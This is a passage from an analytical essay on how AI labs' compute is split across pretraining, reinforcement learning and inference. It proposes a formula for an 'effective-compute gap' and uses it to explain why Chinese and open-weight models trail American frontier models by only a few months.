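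Accounting changes will weaken the link further. Anthropic used to record most of its compute as an expense when the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and it accounts for these leases more like investments. Strauss and O'Reilly also criticize the filing for omitting the number of tokens processed, the cost per token, and how much of the contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or Anthropic is using.

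Suppliers' filings fill some of these gaps. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing that says Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two datacentres. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the deal covers the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s in one datacentre, plus part of the other. The price is therefore at most $5.70 per H100-hour, and lower if the second datacentre's capacity is included. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00. The filing shows what Anthropic rents but not whether it uses those chips for RL or to serve customers.

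### From chips to inference capacity

OpenAI disclosed that its datacentres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents using the chips' power needs and peak speeds. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill was broadly similar.

Comparing two companies' compute is harder. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, which would mean OpenAI had 1.4 times as much compute as Anthropic. Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents would make the ratio at most 1.7, while the two companies' cloud bills for 2025 imply a ratio of about 2.4. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since Anthropic probably added much of its capacity late in the year. Outsiders know roughly how many chips Google owns but not how many its AI developers can use, so Epoch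 AI can't tell whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

Outsiders who knew the exact chip count still couldn't determine inference capacity, because each chip's output depends on how many users it serves at once. Suppose a model has 30 billion active parameters, each taking up one byte, and a chip can read 3 trillion bytes and perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The chip has to read all 30 billion bytes to generate one token for one user, so it can generate at most 100 tokens per second. That takes 6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, or 0.3 per cent of the chip's peak. If it serves 100 users at once, each reading of the parameters produces 100 tokens, and it can generate up to 10,000 tokens per second.

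Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes how, in real systems, serving many requests together raises each chip's output but slows the reply to each user. Long agent tasks benefit less from this because the chip must also read each task's own earlier text. For this reason, the benchmark described in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* includes a separate test with long coding tasks.

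Faster memory therefore adds inference capacity without adding any FLOP per second. This helps explain why, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year while 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6. The first figure uses an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Agent capacity per unit of peak compute thus rose by a factor of about 1.8. If a leader's chips resemble this year's average and a follower's resemble last year's, a ninefold lead in peak compute is a 16-fold lead in the capacity to run agents. A follower whose chips have slow arithmetic but fast memory would be closer to the leader than the chip count suggests.

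Research and inference compute are also becoming harder to separate inside companies, because researchers use coding agents, which run on inference compute, to do research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month.

### Which way the errors run

Some of these blind spots make a leader's advantage look too small and others make it look too large.

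| What the estimate does | Error in the leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Counts only pretraining when the leader puts a larger share into RL | Too small |
| Applies pretraining's utilisation to the chips a leader uses for RL | Too large |
| Treats all research spending as if it went into finished models | Too large if the follower needs fewer experiments |
| Converts spending at one price when the leader pays more per chip | Too large |
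| Counts chips by peak speed when the leader's are newer | Too small for inference |
| Misses some of the follower's chips | Too large |
| Leaves out models that run on other companies' chips | Depends on who relies on them more |

Missing chips are a particular problem when estimating China's compute. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

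The last row applies to both sides. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to leading American models, and counting the chips they use for this would add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute. Sacra notes that American cloud companies also run Moonshot's Kimi K3, which reaches users there without using Moonshot's own chips.

These errors needn't cancel, because they affect different stages. If an order of magnitude of pretraining is worth three of RL, as Ord estimates, a tenfold error in the RL ratio matters about as much as a 2.2-fold error in the pretraining ratio. Outsiders know least about RL, but at that rate their errors there matter less than pretraining errors of the same size.

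### Legal thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. When legislators drafted the act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so errors in estimating the rest had little effect on the total.

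Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. Post-training with slightly more than 3 per cent as much compute would put it over, but DeepSeek hasn't published its post-training compute. Reasoning training also makes models below the threshold more capable. If it lets a developer match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, a model just under 10²⁵ FLOP can now do what used to take nearly 10²⁶.

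The result also depends on which operations a law counts. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining budget. The AI Act counts such compute, but a Biden administration executive order, no longer in force, did not. Current rules typically count the compute used to train a distilled model but not the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Rules also leave out the compute used to train reward models.

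Thresholds on training compute cannot capture inference compute, even though AISI's hacking tests showed that a larger token budget alone can make a model's time horizon several times longer.

Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds, because developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts and auditors can check it afterwards. A threshold only needs to identify models that deserve a closer look, and tests can then measure what those models can do. Regulators, unlike other outsiders, can require a developer to report its RL chip-hours, but they would still have to decide how much a chip-hour of RL should count compared with a chip-hour of pretraining.

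## Combining the stages into one effective-compute gap

Exchange rates make it possible to add up a leader's advantages in pretraining, RL and inference by converting every ratio into pretraining compute. Suppose one order of magnitude of pretraining is worth r orders of magnitude of RL, or i of inference. The gap between a leader L and a follower F is then

G = log₁₀(P_L / P_F) + (1/r) log₁₀(R_L / R_F) + (1/i) log₁₀(I_L / I_F)

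P and R are the compute each side has used for pretraining and RL, and I is the inference compute it uses per task. The effective-compute gap, 10^G, is the factor by which the leader's pretraining compute would have to exceed the follower's to produce the same difference in capability if the two sides were equal in everything else.

The formula is only an illustration, because it combines rates that researchers estimated separately on different models and tests. The table applies it to a leader with 4 times the pretraining compute, 20 times the RL compute and 10 times the inference compute per task of the follower. The table first uses Ord's rates, r = 3 and i = 1.5, and then the most favourable guess for RL, r = 1.5.

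| Stage | Ratio | Orders of magnitude | Contribution if r = 3 | Contribution if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| RL | 20 | 1.30 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Inference per task | 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Total (G) | | | 1.70 | 2.14 |
| Effective-compute gap | | | 50 times | 137 times |

The leader's largest advantage is in RL, but RL contributes the least to the gap at Ord's rate and the most at the other RL rate. The inference rate affects the gap about as much as the RL rate does. With r = 3 and Epoch AI's rounder figure of i = 1, the gap is 109 instead of 50.

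### Why a tenfold lead becomes a hundredfold gap

If the leader has ten times as much compute in every stage, Ord's rates give

G = 1 + 1/3 + 1/1.5 = 2

The effective-compute gap is therefore 100. It is larger than the gap in actual compute because it converts an advantage from three stages into pretraining alone. A follower that could increase only its pretraining compute would need 100 times as much to catch up, while one that could increase compute at all three stages would need 10 times as much.

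An effective-compute gap and a ratio of chips are therefore in different units, and comparing them directly exaggerates the gap. Dividing G by 1 + 1/r + 1/i converts it back. This divisor is 2 at Ord's rates, so the gap of 50 in the table corresponds to a leader with 7 times as much compute in every stage. With r = 1.5 the divisor is 2.33, and the gap of 137 corresponds to 8 times as much. The two estimates describe almost the same lead, even though they look very different in pretraining units.

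### What a poor division costs

Followers could in principle make up for a shortage of chips by dividing them better than the leader does, but under the formula the gain is small. If r = 3, the best division gives a quarter of training compute to RL. Giving RL only 5 per cent reduces effective compute by a factor of 1.35, which a developer could make up with 25 per cent more training compute. Giving RL half reduces effective compute by a factor of only 1.19.

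The loss is larger if the RL share is extreme or if RL is worth more. A developer that gives RL half a per cent of its compute loses a factor of 2.8. If r = 1.5, the best share is 40 per cent, and a developer that stays at 5 per cent loses a factor of 2.5. Even these losses are small compared with the 81-fold gap that, at Ord's rates, comes from having a ninth as many chips.

### Different strategies for the same follower

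A follower can gain much more by avoiding some of the computation. As in the earlier example, the leader has 90 units of compute and the follower has 10, but the leader now uses the best split at Ord's rates, with 45 units for pretraining, 15 for RL and 30 for inference. The table gives the leader's advantage in each stage under five strategies. Both sides handle the same number of tasks except in the last two rows.

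| What the follower does | Pretraining | RL | Inference per task | Gap if r = 3 | Gap if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the leader's shares | 9 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 169 |
| Downloads a model and puts most of its compute into RL | 4.5 | 2.1 | 10 | 27 | 35 |
| Distils what the leader learned from RL | 9 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Thinks as long as the leader, on a ninth as many tasks | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 39 |
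| Does all three | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the second row, the follower starts from a model that someone else pretrained with 10 units, then puts 7 of its own units into RL and 3 into inference. At r = 3 this is too much RL. If the follower put one-third of its units into RL and two-thirds into inference, the gap would be 20 instead of 27.

The third row is optimistic because it assumes that the follower copies everything the leader learned from RL. If distillation instead makes the follower's RL compute ten times as effective, the effective gap shrinks by a factor of 10^(1/3), or 2.2. If it makes that compute a hundred times as effective, the gap shrinks by a factor of 4.6. Epoch AI guessed from benchmark scores that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller, which is in the same range.

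In the last row, only the difference in pretraining remains. Distillation takes so little compute that the follower can use nearly all 10 units for inference, which is enough to handle almost a third as many tasks as the leader.

Moonshot tried something close to the second strategy in October 2026, though with its own weights. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute, including RL on tasks from hundreds of fields. Moonshot says each increase in RL compute brought "stable, predictable returns". On its own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Moonshot doesn't say how much RL compute it added, so we can't use the improvement to estimate r.

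### Better answers or more of them

The fourth strategy works because a developer decides how many tasks will share its inference chips. A leader with nine times the follower's inference capacity can use nine times as much compute on each task, handle nine times as many tasks, or do some of both:

9 = (ratio of compute per task) × (ratio of tasks)

Only the first factor, how much longer the leader thinks about each task, belongs in the formula for G. If the leader has a ninefold advantage in pretraining, RL and inference compute, the gap in answer quality is 81 when it uses its whole inference advantage for longer thinking. The gap is 39 when it thinks three times as long on three times as many tasks, and 19 when it thinks no longer than the follower but produces nine times as many answers. Applying the full factor of 9 to both thinking time and the number of tasks would count the same chips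 twice.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) applies this to the release of a new model. A developer that has finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies. But if the model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task as an equally capable model that gets its ability from pretraining, the developer can run it on only 1 per cent as many tasks. The developer could instead run the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed, but this would not increase the total work done each day.

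Ord also concludes that downloaded or stolen weights are worth less to someone who wants to run a large service, because they must still pay for the inference. The weights remain valuable to someone who needs only a few answers, such as, in his example, a person looking for information about chemical or biological weapons. A user can put 1,000 times the normal compute into one hard problem, whereas extra pretraining can't be aimed at a single problem. A follower's best answer can therefore be close to the leader's even when the follower has far less total capacity.

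The number of copies matters more when countries use AI throughout their economies. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage over China in AI compute at about 9 to 1. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, he argues, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough for several defenders against every AI attacker. If China's total compute is one unit, and both countries used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, which would raise the ratio to 17 to 1.

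Some of these workers can do AI research, so a lab that runs more copies can later end up with better models. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, because researchers can't usefully run every experiment at once.

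Inference can also improve the next model directly. DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, search thousands of positions before each move, then trained its network to predict the moves that the search chose. The better network made the next round of search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the cycle. Ord gives the final program's rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, the latter being about the level of a human professional. Inference compute used once during training therefore produced a lasting improvement in the network. Ord thinks developers might do the same with language models, but noted in October 2025 that none had yet shown it working.

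### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula adds the three stages, which assumes that pretraining doesn't change how much a model gains from RL. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that it does. In the first example, the leader has four times the follower's pretraining compute. If all the extra compute went into training on more text, and the follower gained 5 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute, the leader would gain about 6 points under the chess law.

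This steeper curve applies to all of the leader's RL, not just the RL it has done beyond the follower's. Suppose the follower has scaled RL by two orders of magnitude from its starting point and the leader by 3.3. At r = 3, the follower has gained 0.67 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the leader, whose curve is a fifth steeper, has gained 1.32. The RL term is then 0.65 instead of 0.43, and the total gap rises from 50x to 84x. The result depends on how much RL each side has already done, not just on the ratio between them.

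Saturation has the opposite effect and makes the formula overstate G. Once both sides have run out of useful RL tasks, or already use so many thinking tokens that more would not help, a ratio of 20 or 10 adds almost nothing to G, but the formula still counts it at the full rate.

The rates also differ so much between tasks that the same leader's gap can be almost any size. The table keeps the ratios at 4, 20 and 10 and changes only the rates, using values that illustrate the range found in experiments.

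| Task | r | i | Effective-compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts, if only pretraining helps | No effect | No effect | 4 |
| Advice the model can't check | 3 | No effect | 11 |
| Ord's general rates | 3 | 1.5 | 50 |
| Programs that reliable tests can check | 3 | 0.5 | About 1,100 |

The last figure means that a follower that kept its inference fixed would need an enormous pretraining run to catch up. But it could close most of the gap, reducing it to 11, by making ten times as many attempts. A large effective-compute gap can therefore take little compute to close if it comes from the stage where compute has the most effect.

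Finally, the formula treats the follower's capability as the result of its own compute alone, but a follower that distils the leader's models also benefits from the leader's compute. If the leader doubles its training compute and releases the resulting model, the follower gets a better teacher model, so its lag may hardly change. The formula also leaves out differences in methods and data, which would need a separate term.

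### Nine to one, and a few months behind

Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 seems hard to reconcile with how closely Chinese models follow American ones. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, in the Hoover Institution publication Freedom Frequency, similarly gives the United States about seven times as much compute and a lead of six to nine months. Most measurements of the lag concern open-weight models. The best of these are Chinese, so their lag is a reasonable guide to China's, though some Chinese developers keep their strongest models closed.

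Epoch AI found that open models have lagged the frontier in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026, as measured by its index of benchmarks. The lag was longer in hacking and other cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured it for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index in October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AISI had earlier reported a slightly shorter lag for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those whose questions developers can't see.

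| Source | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

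To compare these lags with the formula, G has to be divided by the speed at which the best models improve. By Ho's best guess, better methods are worth one order of magnitude of training compute a year. Compute is growing too. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If every stage grows at that rate, Ord's rates make this worth another 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. The frontier then advances by about 1.8 orders of magnitude a year, and

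lag in months = 12 × G / 1.8

A ninefold lead in every stage gives a predicted lag of 13 months, longer than any in the table. Across Ho's full range for better methods, 2 to 50 times a year, the lag is 9 to 21 months. Ho's estimate may already include some of the gains from RL and longer reasoning. If so, the frontier advances at a rate below 1.8, and the predicted lag is longer.

Three corrections bring the prediction down. Each row below keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

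| Assumption | Effective-compute gap | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|
| The leader has 9 times as much compute in every stage | 81 | 13 months |
| The ratio between individual labs is 3.5 | 12 | 7 months |
| Both models think equally long on the test | 5.3 | 5 months |
| The follower has copied the gains from RL | 3.5 | 4 months |

The first correction is needed because American compute is divided among several leading labs, each of which trains its own models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the related point that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than a single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough for one strong model, but the shortage mainly limits how many other models, experiments and users it can support. Parrack also considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States doesn't. If four American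 labs split nine units of compute equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project with one unit.

However, a ratio of 3.5 is too low for some Chinese developers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At a ratio of 10 in every stage, the formula predicts a 13-month lag for Zhipu AI. That is about twice the lag Barry measured for GLM-5.3, so the choice of ratio can't be the whole explanation.

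The second correction matters because benchmarks measure the quality of answers. A tester can let a Chinese model think for as long as an American one, since a few hundred questions take little compute. The score then doesn't reflect most of the leader's advantage in inference, although that advantage still determines how many customers each side can serve. This explanation fits the evidence best because it allows both a large compute ratio and a short lag. It also means that a three-month lag on a benchmark is a poor measure of how much useful work each country's models can do.

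Copying is harder to measure, and the last row assumes that it removes the entire advantage in RL. An older pair of models gives some idea of how much copying and better methods can together shorten a lag. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. With equal RL and inference, a tenfold difference in pretraining implies a lag of nearly seven months. Raschka found that R1 was 130 days behind o1, or a little over four months.

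The number of AI chips a company owns is a poor guide to how good its model will be. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world, but its Ergo, the leading American open model, is almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have used only a small share of its chips for Ergo.

Measured lags may also understate how far followers are behind. Open models are roughly four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, as one would expect if developers train on material that resembles the public questions. A lag of nine months corresponds to an effective gap of about 22, much closer to the uncorrected lab-to-lab prediction of 12 than to the final figure of 3.5. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. If a leader keeps its models private for three months, a measured lag of three months is an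 actual lag of six.

A change in the lag is also hard to interpret. AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber through most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind more recently. Open models may have narrowed the capability gap. But lag is the gap divided by the speed of progress, so it would also have fallen this much if the gap had stayed constant and the best models had begun to improve about one and a half times as fast.

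In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the ratio of total compute had changed little over time, and that this was why the capability gap had stayed roughly constant. This fits the formula, in which constant ratios and steady progress give a constant lag. The stable lag is also evidence that followers recover much of what faster research gives the leader. If a leader's methods improved 1.9 times as fast as a follower's and none of the improvements spread, the gap would widen by almost half an order of magnitude each year. Epoch AI expects that AI research by AI models may eventually widen the gap anyway, because leaders can run more of the best models. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may already be widening.

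Anthropic wants the US government to tighten controls on chips and to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models. In the formula, chip controls act on the compute ratio between labs, while ending distillation would restore the RL term. Starting from the four-month lag in the last row, doubling the compute ratio would add two months at r = 3, and ending distillation would add a little over one. At r = 1.5, ending distillation would have the larger effect, adding a little over two months compared with a little under two from doubling the compute ratio.
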